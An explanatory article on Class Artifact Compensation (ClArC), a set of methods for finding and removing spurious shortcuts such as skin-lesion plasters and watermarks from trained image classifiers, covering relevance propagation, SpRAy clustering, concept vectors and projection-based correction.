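# Class Artifact Compensation: removing spurious concepts from trained neural networks

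## Shortcuts in trained models and the tools for inspecting them

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods for correcting an image classifier that relies on the wrong feature of its images. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) and the Technical University of Berlin have developed it since 2019. The methods locate the unwanted feature in a trained network's internal activations and reduce its influence on the output.

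A standard example comes from dermatology. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes photographs of skin lesions, including the ISIC 2019 dataset, which several ClArC papers use. Some photographs show a coloured plaster or patch on the skin beside the lesion. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign cases from the ISIC archive and in none of 2,506 malignant cases. A classifier trained on such images can learn to use a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign.

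To measure this effect, Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16, a widely used image network, on the data. They then cut patches out of benign photographs and pasted them into 361 test photographs of malignant lesions, leaving out cases where the patch covered part of the lesion. The classifier recognised 88.6 per cent of these lesions as malignant before the change and 19.1 per cent afterwards, although the lesions were the same. In a clinic, a patch can easily end up beside a cancer because nobody knows the diagnosis when the photograph is taken.

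### Artifacts, shortcuts and Clever Hans

The patch is an artifact, a feature of the data that correlates with a class label but is not a valid reason for it. The correlation is spurious because it reflects how people gathered the images, and it may vanish or reverse in images from elsewhere. A model takes a shortcut when it uses an artifact to reach correct answers for a wrong reason. Many papers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to involuntary, unconscious cues in his trainer's body language.

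A model trained on data that contains an artifact does not always learn to use it as a shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, which had long gone unnoticed. The older classifier, a Fisher vector model, relied mainly on the tag, while a deep neural network relied on the horse and its rider. Both scored very well on the benchmark. When the researchers added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".

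Deep networks also learn shortcuts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, attribute much of the problem to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn whichever predictive feature is easiest to fit. For example, a bright patch with a sharp edge is easier to fit than the irregular border of a melanoma. A January 2026 review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, lists shortcuts in medical imaging models, which exploit hospital identifiers and scanner properties, and in language models, which exploit patterns in the prompt.

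A dataset usually contains more than one artifact. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) gives a very rough count of the ISIC images in which 13 per cent of cancerous cases and 5 per cent of benign ones show a ruler or similar measure, probably because doctors like to record the size of a lesion they consider dangerous. The networks in that work exploited the rulers too. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained a model on images from which they had removed all information about the lesion, and its accuracy still exceeded a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance. Removing the patch shortcut from a skin lesion model may therefore leave other shortcuts in place.

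### Why test accuracy misses a shortcut

Developers normally test a classifier on images that they set aside before training. These usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same artifacts, so the shortcut works on them as well. As Fraunhofer HHI's *Class Artifact Compensation* page explains, the test therefore severely overestimates how well the model will do on other data. Delzer and Bender add that developers also use such images to choose between candidate models, so a model that relies on a shortcut can be selected for its high accuracy.

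Measuring accuracy separately for different kinds of image makes the problem visible. Each image has an artifact label, which marks whether it contains the artifact. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as one combination of this attribute with a class, so two classes give four groups. Average group accuracy is the mean of the groups' accuracies, with each group counted equally regardless of size. Worst group accuracy is the lowest of these accuracies, and the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes it as the most common measure of robustness to spurious correlations.

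The figures from Nauta and colleagues show what the grouping adds:

| Group | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 99.9% |
| Benign, without patch | 53.7% |
| Malignant, without patch | 88.6% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 19.1% |

This classifier gets about 77 per cent of images right on the unaltered test set. Its average group accuracy is about 65 per cent and its worst group accuracy is 19.1 per cent. The original data has no images in the fourth group, so researchers have to make them. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes adding patches to 479 malignant test images for this reason.

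The classifier's accuracy differs by 46 percentage points between the two benign groups, but the patch accounts for only about 21 of those points. When Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches with generated skin, the classifier still got 78.8 per cent of those images right. They suspect that patches occur more often beside lesions that are plainly benign anyway. Changing only the artifact in an image measures reliance on it more directly than comparing groups of different images.

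A few counterexamples in the training data are often not enough to discourage a shortcut, because a large network can memorise them one by one. In the experiments of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), standard models reached high accuracy on the worst group in the training data but low accuracy on the same group in the test data.

### Layers, activations and fine-tuning

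Finding a shortcut inside a network requires some idea of what the network computes. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. The units that compute these sums are called neurons. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values and the last holds one score for each class.

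The numbers that a layer outputs for one image are its activations. If the layer has *m* neurons, the activations form a vector of *m* numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with *m* dimensions. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, use this to split a network in two at a chosen layer:

$$f(x) = \tilde{f}(a(x))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $a$ is the part of the network that turns the image into activations, and $\tilde{f}$, the head, is the part that turns activations into class scores. ClArC intervenes on the activations passed from $a$ to $\tilde{f}$. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Dreyer and colleagues intervene at the last such layer, reasoning that different concepts are most likely to be separate there.

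Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures the model's error on the training images. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained network, usually for a short time and with different data or a different loss. It can freeze some layers, which keeps their weights fixed. Nauta and colleagues, for instance, took a pretrained VGG16, froze the layers that extract features and trained only the final ones on skin lesions. Dreyer and colleagues fine-tune for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, and freeze every layer up to the join. Changes to those layers could shift the artifact's representation during the correction.

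### Tracing a decision back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, shows how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. It treats the score of one class as a quantity of relevance and distributes it backwards through the network one layer at a time.

Take a neuron that holds relevance 2. During the forward computation two neurons in the layer below fed into it, one contributing 3 and the other 1, where a contribution is the lower neuron's activation multiplied by the connecting weight. LRP divides the relevance in the same proportion. The first neuron supplied three quarters of the total and gets 1.5; the second gets 0.5. A lower neuron that feeds several upper neurons collects a share from each. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) gives the general rule:

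$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

In this formula, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of lower neuron $i$ to upper neuron $j$, and $R$ is relevance. The shares that each upper neuron passes down add up to its own relevance, a property that *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares to the conservation of current at the nodes of an electrical circuit. When the procedure reaches the pixels, their scores add up to the class score at the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that conservation is exact when there are no bias terms, the constants that a layer may add to its weighted sums.

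The plain rule can produce very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1, so a relevance of 2 is split into shares of 60 and −58. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) describes a common fix, adding a small stabilising term that keeps the denominator away from zero. Other variants give more weight to positive contributions than to negative ones.

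Plotting the pixel scores as an image produces a relevance map. For the horse photographs, such a map highlighted the corner with the source tag. A map shows where the relevant pixels are, but a person has to identify what is there and decide whether it matters. Maps are also less helpful when the artifact has no specific location. For example, a change in brightness from one X-ray machine to another affects every pixel, including those that show the bone.

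### A concept as a direction

A concept activation vector (CAV), proposed by Kim and colleagues in 2018, describes a feature by its effect on a network's activations, wherever the feature appears in the image. To compute a CAV, one runs images with and without the concept through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then finds a boundary between the two sets of activations. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the side where the concept is present.

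Suppose a layer had two neurons, with activations near (5, 1) for images with a patch and near (1, 1) for images without one. The direction from "no patch" to "patch" would be (1, 0), along the first neuron. Real layers have many more neurons, and a concept generally spreads over many of them, but the geometry is the same. Multiplying each of an image's activations by the matching number in the CAV and adding the products measures how far the image lies in the concept's direction.

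That figure describes only the representation. An image can lie far along the patch direction even if the network's head does not use that direction, just as the tag was in the horse pictures whether or not a classifier relied on it. The vector is also only an estimate. Dreyer and colleagues warn that the direction that best separates two clouds of points does not always point from one to the other, so they prefer a different calculation.

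### Earlier remedies and the ClArC workflow

Deleting the images that contain an artifact and retraining would have removed about 41 per cent of all images in the data of Nauta and colleagues. They instead painted over the patches and retrained the classifier, which then treated benign lesions almost identically with and without a patch. But pasting a patch into images of malignant lesions still lowered the share that the retrained classifier recognised from 83.9 to 51.2 per cent. Nauta and colleagues suggest that its predictions were unreliable on these images because it had never seen a patch in training. If so, cleaning the data had removed the correlation between patches and benign lesions without teaching the model to ignore patches. Dreyer and colleagues also object to data cleaning because it requires full retraining and often a great deal of manual work.

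Another approach changes the loss instead of the images. In Right for the Right Reasons (Ross and colleagues, 2017), a person masks the irrelevant region of each image, and training adds a penalty when the output is sensitive to pixels inside the mask. *Interpretations are useful* applied a related penalty to the ISIC patches. It didn't need hand-drawn masks because a standard segmentation algorithm could find the patches by their colour. Few artifacts are so distinct from their surroundings, and no mask can isolate a colour shift that covers the whole image.

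ClArC replaces the mask with the artifact label, one yes or no per image. Christopher Anders and colleagues described the approach in a December 2019 preprint. *XAI for Analyzing and Unlearning Spurious Correlations in ImageNet* (Anders, 2020) presented it as a way to fine-tune an existing model, at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020. *Finding and removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gave the full account in the journal *Information Fusion* and also covered correcting a model after training by inserting extra layers into the network. Two extensions appeared at conferences in 2024. Dreyer and colleagues presented Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), first released as a preprint in August 2023, and *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC). The original method is still used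 as a baseline for newer ones. For example, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) compares its own correction with Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) on the coloured patches.

All versions follow the same three steps:

1. Find the artifact. The Berlin group does this with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters large numbers of relevance maps, and a person then decides which clusters reflect a shortcut.
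2. Model the artifact. The artifact labels from the first step divide the images into two sets, from which one computes a CAV.
3. Correct the model. A-ClArC and RR-ClArC fine-tune it, while Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) and R-ClArC alter its activations as it runs.

Mistakes in one step affect the later ones. If the labels miss many of the patches, the CAV will be a poor estimate of the patch direction. If the CAV also captures something about benign moles, the third step will weaken the model's use of that too.

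## Finding the artifact by clustering relevance maps

ClArC needs artifact labels, but at first nobody may know that an artifact exists. Inspecting relevance maps one by one would take far too long for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs, and an artifact in a small share of the images would be easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed SpRAy to group the maps by similarity, so that a person has to examine only a few groups.

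### From relevance maps to clusters

SpRAy usually handles one class at a time, such as horses. It starts with an LRP relevance map for every image in the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues shrink the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the later steps and makes the statistics more manageable.

The next step turns the maps into a graph. Each map is a node, and edges connect it to the few maps that resemble it most. Delzer and Bender describe one way to compute the weight of the edge between maps $i$ and $j$:

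$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two maps written as lists of numbers, and $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls as the maps become less alike. Pairs of maps that are not near neighbours get a weight of zero.

From these weights one computes the graph Laplacian, a matrix that compares each node with its neighbours:

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

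In this formula, $S$ holds the edge weights, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the total weights of each node's edges. If each map is assigned a number, multiplying the list of these numbers by $L$ gives, for each map, the difference between its number and the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.

In a set of six horse photographs, suppose four have maps that highlight the animal, two have maps that highlight a source tag, and no edge connects the two groups. If each animal map gets a 1 and each tag map a 0, every map has the same number as its neighbours. Multiplying this list of numbers by $L$ therefore gives zero everywhere, so the list is an eigenvector of $L$ with eigenvalue zero. The reverse assignment, 0 for the animal maps and 1 for the tag maps, is another. Using the two lists as coordinates puts all four animal maps at (1, 0) and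 both tag maps at (0, 1). Coordinates of this kind make up the spectral embedding.

In real data, a few weak edges connect the groups. One eigenvalue is still exactly zero, because assigning the same number to every map always gives zero. With two groups, the second eigenvalue is slightly above zero, and maps in the same group land near each other instead of on a single point. A jump in the sorted eigenvalues, called an eigengap, suggests how many groups there are. A standard clustering algorithm such as k-means can then assign each map to a group. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP plot the maps as dots on a plane for viewing, keeping similar maps close together.

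Finally, a person looks at the images and maps in each cluster and decides whether the highlighted feature is a valid reason for the class. If it is an artifact, the images in that cluster get the artifact label "yes" and the remaining images get "no". These labels record where the model used the artifact, so an image that contains the artifact can still get "no" if the model ignored it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on the horse photographs and the Fisher vector classifier. One cluster contained maps that highlighted the horse and rider, and another contained maps that highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. Maps that highlighted the source tag formed two clusters, one for portrait and one for landscape photographs, presumably because the tag sits in a different place in each format.

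SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the deep network, the one that had correctly relied on the horse and rider. This network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they earlier inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye.

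### Why unusual activations do not give artifacts away

Looking for images with unusual activations would be simpler than computing a relevance map for every image. This works for backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding a trigger to some training images and changing their labels. Anders and colleagues tested whether it also works for naturally occurring artifacts. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. They added the patch to 25 per cent of the airplane pictures in one version to imitate an artifact, and to 10 per cent of the training pictures in the other, which they relabelled as airplanes to plant a backdoor. They then trained a simple convolutional network on each version.

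They chose Spectral Signature, which Tran and colleagues had developed to detect backdoors. It takes all images labelled "airplane", finds the direction in which their activations vary most, and scores each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random image with the patch scores higher than a random image without it, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor and barely above 0.5 for the artifact.

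A backdoor image might show a frog labeled "airplane". Only the patch connects the image to that label, so the network has to learn to let the patch override everything else in the picture. The activations for such an image therefore differ sharply from those for real airplanes. A picture with the artifact, however, does show an airplane. The network can also use the wings, so the artifact has less influence, and the largest variation among airplane pictures comes from something else.

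Both networks were weak, with validation accuracies of 46.6 and 49.1 per cent. The experiment is good evidence against this outlier method, but Anders and colleagues report no SpRAy result for the same pictures, so it does not compare the two methods.

### Ranking a thousand classes by suspicion

Reading eigenvalues by eye is practical for 20 classes but not for 1,000. Anders and colleagues therefore added a score that ranks classes by how clearly their relevance maps fall into separate clusters. It comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread within clusters, $S^{(w)}$, with the spread between them, $S^{(b)}$:

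$$S^{(w)} = \sum_{k}\sum_{i \in C_k} (x_i - \mu_k)(x_i - \mu_k)^\top, \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_{k} (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top$$

Each $x_i$ is the position of one map in the spectral embedding, $\mu_k$ is the mean of cluster $C_k$, and $\mu$ is the mean of all maps. The analysis finds the directions in which the clusters are far apart relative to their own width, and this yields a separability $R$ for the clustering. Since nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, Anders and colleagues average $R$ over a set $\mathbb{K}$ of different clusterings:

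$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

A high $\tau$ means that the model reaches the same class by clearly different routes, one of which may be a shortcut.

Anders and colleagues tested the score $\tau$ on known artifacts using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They made ten versions of the dataset, each with 20 per cent of the images of one digit in a distinctive colour, and trained a network on each. Then they coloured every validation image to measure how many errors the colour caused. For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, the score was high and the colour cut accuracy from about 98 or 99 per cent to below 30 per cent. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the colour. The score failed for 8, where it was close to zero even though the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8. It also somewhat overstated the colour's effect for 1, where it was high but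 the colour caused comparatively little confusion.

Nobody has a full list of ImageNet's artifacts, so Anders and colleagues inspected 103 classes by hand for a VGG16 network: the 20 with the highest $\tau$, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Within each set, they measured how well $\tau$ separated classes with a likely artifact from classes without one. The AUC was high among the top 20 but close to chance among the random and bottom classes, where artifacts turned up only sporadically. Since some turned up even in the bottom 20, a class with a low $\tau$ can still contain an artifact.

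Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this check is partly subjective. They decided what counted as an artifact from ImageNet's class descriptions and their own understanding of the pictures. The artifacts they counted are also only candidates, since finding a likely artifact in the images does not establish how much the network's output depends on it.

The finds themselves were quite varied:

- In "garbage truck", a well-separated cluster of images shared the same watermark.
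- "Carton" had two artifacts, a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle of the image and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. The second also appears in many other classes.
- In "stole", a type of shawl, one cluster showed mannequins, and the relevance was high on their heads.
- The "mountain bike" images included a group with a grey border and a watermark.
- "Laptop" had a strikingly high score because of many near-copies of one picture. They showed the same computer, rendered from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on its lid.

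### Clustering relevance in hidden layers

Comparing maps pixel by pixel can make the same artifact in two places look like two strategies, as the two clusters for the horse tag show. On its way back to the pixels, LRP also assigns relevance to the neurons in each hidden layer, and SpRAy can cluster those values instead, even though a person cannot view them as a picture. Delzer and Bender note that clustering these values helps with features that overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and a background texture.

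Anders and colleagues compared $\tau$ at the input and at several hidden layers for three ImageNet classes. It was highest at the input for "laptop" and "mountain bike", and at the fourth layer for "swimming trunks". To find the images responsible, they divided the swimming trunks class into 32 clusters, left out one cluster at a time and recorded how far $\tau$ fell. The two clusters with the largest effect contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third revealed a shortcut. Its pictures showed male upper bodies, which often appear with trunks but should not be used to identify them.

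Here, an automatic rule that treated the most separable cluster as the artifact would have labeled valid pictures of trunks as artifacts, and the correction would then have targeted a feature the model should use. Anders and colleagues conclude that a person still has to make the final decision.

They also suggest that simple artifacts separate best near the input and complex ones deeper in the network. Three classes are not much evidence, but Delzer and Bender saw a similar pattern in a 2026 test. A simple brightness artifact formed cleaner clusters at layer 6 of their network than at layer 12, the penultimate layer. More complex artifacts usually separated best in the last layers. The choice of layer affected the quality of the labels more than any other SpRAy setting, and finding a good layer took a lot of trial and error.

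### How accurate the labels are

Delzer and Bender knew the true artifact labels for their images, so they could measure how many of SpRAy's labels were right. They deliberately made the test difficult. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, split into two classes of 500. In the symmetric versions, 98 per cent of one class had the artifact, as did 2 per cent of the other. In the asymmetric versions, half of one class had it, as did 2 per cent of the other. The smallest groups therefore contained 10 images.

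Squares is a synthetic dataset in which the network judges the brightness of a small square, and the artifact is the brightness of the background. The CelebA datasets consist of celebrity portraits, which the network sorts by smile or by hair colour. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue whose colour depends on the hospital, and Follicles shows ovarian follicles whose size correlates with their stage of growth. SpRAy produced four groups for each dataset, and the table gives the share of correct artifact labels in the least and most accurate group.

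| Dataset | Artifact | Least accurate group | Most accurate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 81.8% | 100% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 98.4% | 100% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | Watermark opacity | 20.0% | 99.4% |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | Watermark opacity | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
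| Camelyon17, symmetric | Colour cast | Labels for one class only | Labels for one class only |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Colour cast | 64.5% | 99.8% |
| Follicles | Follicle size | 63.4% | 96.5% |

The labels for Squares were nearly perfect. In the symmetric version, only about three of the 1,000 were wrong, and the 81.8 per cent comes from two mistakes in a group of 11. The result for smiling faces was much worse. Ten of the faces without a smile had a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 faces in the watermarked group, but only six of them belonged there.

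That is surprising for a watermark, since SpRAy had easily found the source tag on horse images. But those images either had the tag or didn't, whereas every CelebA image in this test had a watermark and only its opacity varied. Delzer and Bender also suspect that the smallest groups had too few images to form a consistent pattern.

SpRAy sometimes grouped the images by something other than the intended artifact. A few Camelyon17 images had a black bar across part of them, and by chance all of these showed healthy tissue. SpRAy separated these images instead of those with a different colour cast. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour rather than by gender. These clusters may well reflect real shortcuts that the researchers had not planned, but they had no labels to check this. The missing results in the table therefore mean that SpRAy did not isolate the intended artifact,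 though it may have found others.

The figures also depend on a good deal of manual work. Delzer and Bender tried four automatic clustering algorithms on the spectral embedding, but only DBSCAN produced usable labels, and only occasionally, possibly because the group sizes were very unequal. For the results in the table, they drew t-SNE and UMAP plots with many different settings and marked the clusters by hand in an interactive program called ViRelAy. They knew which artifact they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results. The accuracies are therefore closer to a best case than to what a hospital could expect with an unfamiliar model. Even so, corrections based on these labels usually worked less well than corrections based on the true labels.

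### Shortcuts that no available image reveals

SpRAy cannot expose a shortcut if none of the available images contains the artifact. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) describes a user who receives a trained model without its training data. Suppose the model identifies horses by a copyright tag, but the user's horse pictures have no tags. The model's predictions are correct, the relevance maps highlight the horses, and the user approves the model. Later the model classifies a tagged picture of a cat as a horse.

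This situation is common with foundation models, large general-purpose models that many people adapt to their own tasks. Unsupervised models, which are trained without class labels, can also learn shortcuts. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) cites a paper by Kauffmann and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) that used explanation methods to reveal such shortcuts. A classifier built on an unsupervised model could inherit a shortcut that it would not have learned from its own training images.

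Linhardt and colleagues respond by weakening every part of the model that the user's images have not exercised. Their method, Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization, has two aims. It keeps the explanations for the available images close to the original ones, and it reduces the model's sensitivity to everything else. With some simplifying assumptions, this comes down to multiplying the activation $a_i$ of each neuron by a fixed factor:

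$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$ is the neuron's average squared activation on the user's images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pruning. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a neuron that responds to horses, with an average squared activation of 4, keeps about 98 per cent of its output. A neuron that responds to copyright tags, with an average of 0.001 on the tag-free images, keeps about 1 per cent.

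The same neuron often responds to both horses and tags, and then this rule cannot separate them. A second version, PCA-EGEM, therefore applies the factor to directions in activation space instead of single neurons. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the user's images vary most, and shrinks the others. It should shrink the tag direction, because tag-free images hardly vary along it.

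To test the method, Linhardt and colleagues pruned models using only data without the artifact, then evaluated them on data that contained it. On both images and text, the pruned models relied much less on the artifact and were more accurate when it appeared. Unlike ClArC, the method requires no artifact labels and no guess about what the artifact might be. However, it cannot distinguish an unseen artifact from an unseen valid feature. If a user's skin images included no examples of a rare cancer, pruning could weaken the features the model needs to recognise it.

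### Discovery without artifact labels

Two methods from 2026 search for suspicious features inside the network. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth et al., 2026) starts from the model's mistakes. It crops patches from the images that the model assigns to a class and records the model's activations on them. Non-negative matrix factorisation breaks these down into a few concept vectors that add up to approximately the original values. On Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, one concept might represent the bird and another the sea.

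For each misclassified image, the method computes how the activations would have to change to reduce the error. When the model misclassifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the image already shows the right kind of bird, so the correction tends to add the sea concept. When the model misclassifies a landbird on water as a waterbird, the correction tends to remove the sea concept. Concepts for the birds themselves change less consistently. A concept's bias score is the average of two rates: how often the correction adds the concept to images that the model wrongly left out of the class, and how often it removes the concept from images that the model wrongly included.

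On Waterbirds, concepts scoring above 0.55 were mainly about the background, which filled more than 80 per cent of their most typical patches on average. Vitry and colleagues then removed these concepts from the activations as the model ran, using a method inspired by P-ClArC. This raised worst group accuracy from 45.9 to 63.8 per cent, whereas removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7 per cent.

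On CelebA, where the model had to recognise blond hair, the same procedure raised worst group accuracy from 43.4 to 53.8 per cent, still close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two classes. Random removal gave 45.4 per cent on average, but results varied so much between runs that the comparison is less convincing than on Waterbirds. The selected concepts were only weakly related to gender, the intended artifact, and seemed to represent hair length and shape. SpRAy had also failed to isolate gender in these portraits. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over the whole face, so no single patch captures it.

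Their method needs class labels and enough misclassified images to analyse. They also chose the threshold of 0.55 on datasets whose artifacts they knew, but used it on CelebA without adjustment.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a method that does not require the model to make mistakes. They study vision transformers, image networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches. For each transformer, they train a second network to reproduce part of its computation using a large set of concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. The second network's weights indicate how strongly one concept promotes another, and together these weights form what they call a concept circuit.

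To find shortcuts, the procedure compares these weights with how often each concept appears in ordinary photographs of the class. If a concept strongly promotes "freight car" but rarely appears in pictures of freight cars, the model may have learned a spurious correlation. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the procedure flagged graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird", both of which earlier research had identified as spurious features. Chen and colleagues give only these two examples, so it is unclear how often the procedure misses an artifact or flags a valid concept. It would also miss an artifact that is common in the comparison photographs, since it treats concepts that are both frequent and influential as valid. To reduce this risk, Chen and colleagues combined photographs from three datasets.

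They also used concept circuits to correct a model on Waterbirds, which raised its accuracy on waterbirds in front of land from 48 to 71 per cent and lowered its accuracy on landbirds in front of land from 98 to 95 per cent. However, they chose the concepts to remove by comparing training images that had water backgrounds with those that had land backgrounds. Sorting the images this way requires the same information as an artifact label, so the gain does not show that the label-free search works.

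## The four correction methods, step by step

All four versions of ClArC start with a trained network, a chosen layer and a direction $v$ in that layer's activations that represents the artifact. The direction is a CAV scaled to length 1. We assume for now that $v$ is exactly right, since estimating it from data is a separate problem.

A network with two activations is enough to show how the methods differ. The first activation, "lesion", is higher the more benign a lesion looks. The second, "plaster", is higher when there is a plaster beside it. The head combines them into one score for "benign":

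$$\tilde{f}(a) = 2 \cdot \text{lesion} + 3 \cdot \text{plaster}$$

A positive score means benign and a negative score means malignant. A benign mole without a plaster has activations (1, 0) and scores 2, and a malignant lesion without a plaster has activations (−1, 0) and scores −2. Both classifications are correct. But a malignant lesion with a plaster has activations (−1, 1) and scores 1, so the network misses the cancer. The artifact direction is $v$ = (0, 1).

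The weight of 3 comes from training data in which plasters appear only beside benign lesions. Anders and colleagues illustrate the effect with logistic regression, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. Their two classes differed only in height, so the boundary was horizontal. When they shifted some points of one class to the right to imitate an artifact, the boundary tilted. The model still classified every point correctly, but points further to the right now scored higher for that class.

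### P-ClArC: projecting the artifact out

P-ClArC adds a step between the chosen layer and the head. The step replaces the activations $a$ with

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)a + vv^\top z$$

where $z$ is the average activation vector of images without the artifact. The formula takes the part of the activations that lies along the artifact direction, $vv^\top a$, swaps it for the same part of the artifact-free average and keeps everything else.

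If $z$ is at the origin, the malignant lesion with a plaster moves from (−1, 1) to (−1, 0). Its score falls from 1 to −2, so the model now classifies it correctly. The two images without a plaster don't move.

*Reactive Model Correction* derives the formula as the smallest change that does the job. The corrected activations $p$ must match $z$ along $v$, so $v^\top(p - z) = 0$. Moving in any other direction would add distance without helping to meet this condition, so $p$ has the form $a - cv$ for some number $c$. Solving for $c$ gives $v^\top(a - z)$, because $v^\top v = 1$, and the result is the same formula rearranged:

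$$h(a) = a - vv^\top(a - z)$$

The same derivation covers several artifacts at once. With the artifact directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the correction becomes

$$h(a) = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a - z)$$

and $z$ is the average over images that contain none of the artifacts. The factor $(V^\top V)^{-1}$ allows for artifact directions that are not at right angles to each other. With such directions, projecting out first a plaster and then a ruler could partly restore the plaster.

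P-ClArC trains nothing. It needs artifact labels to compute $v$ and $z$, and after that it costs only a small calculation per image. Delzer and Bender included it in their comparison partly because it is so cheap. If the head is linear, with weights $w$ and a constant term $b$, even the extra step is unnecessary, because Anders and colleagues show that it can merge with the head:

$$w'^\top = w^\top(I - vv^\top), \qquad b' = w^\top vv^\top z + b$$

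In the example, the weights (2, 3) become (2, 0).

The new constant $b'$ depends on $z$, so the choice of artifact-free images affects every corrected score. If their average plaster activation were 0.2 instead of 0, each corrected score would be 0.6 higher. A malignant lesion with a lesion activation of −0.2 would then score 0.2 and be classified as benign. Some artifacts, such as background colour or object size, have no natural artifact-free state, so Delzer and Bender had to decide arbitrarily which images to label as having the artifact.

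The method assumes that adding the artifact to an image increases its activation along $v$. It also assumes that all other concepts lie at right angles to $v$, which Anders and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If they do, images without the artifact all have about the same value along $v$, and the projection barely changes them.

*Reactive Model Correction* says that these conditions rarely hold in practice. Suppose a pale patch of skin raises the plaster activation to 0.5 when there is no plaster. P-ClArC removes this signal too, even if the paleness is useful for the diagnosis. It can also increase an activation. For example, it moves an image at (1, −0.5) to (1, 0), which raises the image's score by 1.5. When Dreyer and colleagues used P-ClArC against a timestamp in ResNet-18, another common image network, accuracy rose for some classes that rely on features resembling a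 timestamp. They attribute this to the projection adding the timestamp direction to images that had less of it than average.

### Suppression without unlearning

P-ClArC removes the plaster's influence but leaves the rest of the network as it was. Anders and colleagues therefore say that it suppresses an artifact, like a filter, and does not truly unlearn it. They add that it "will not lead to an increased generalization performance", because the network cannot adapt its weights to use other features.

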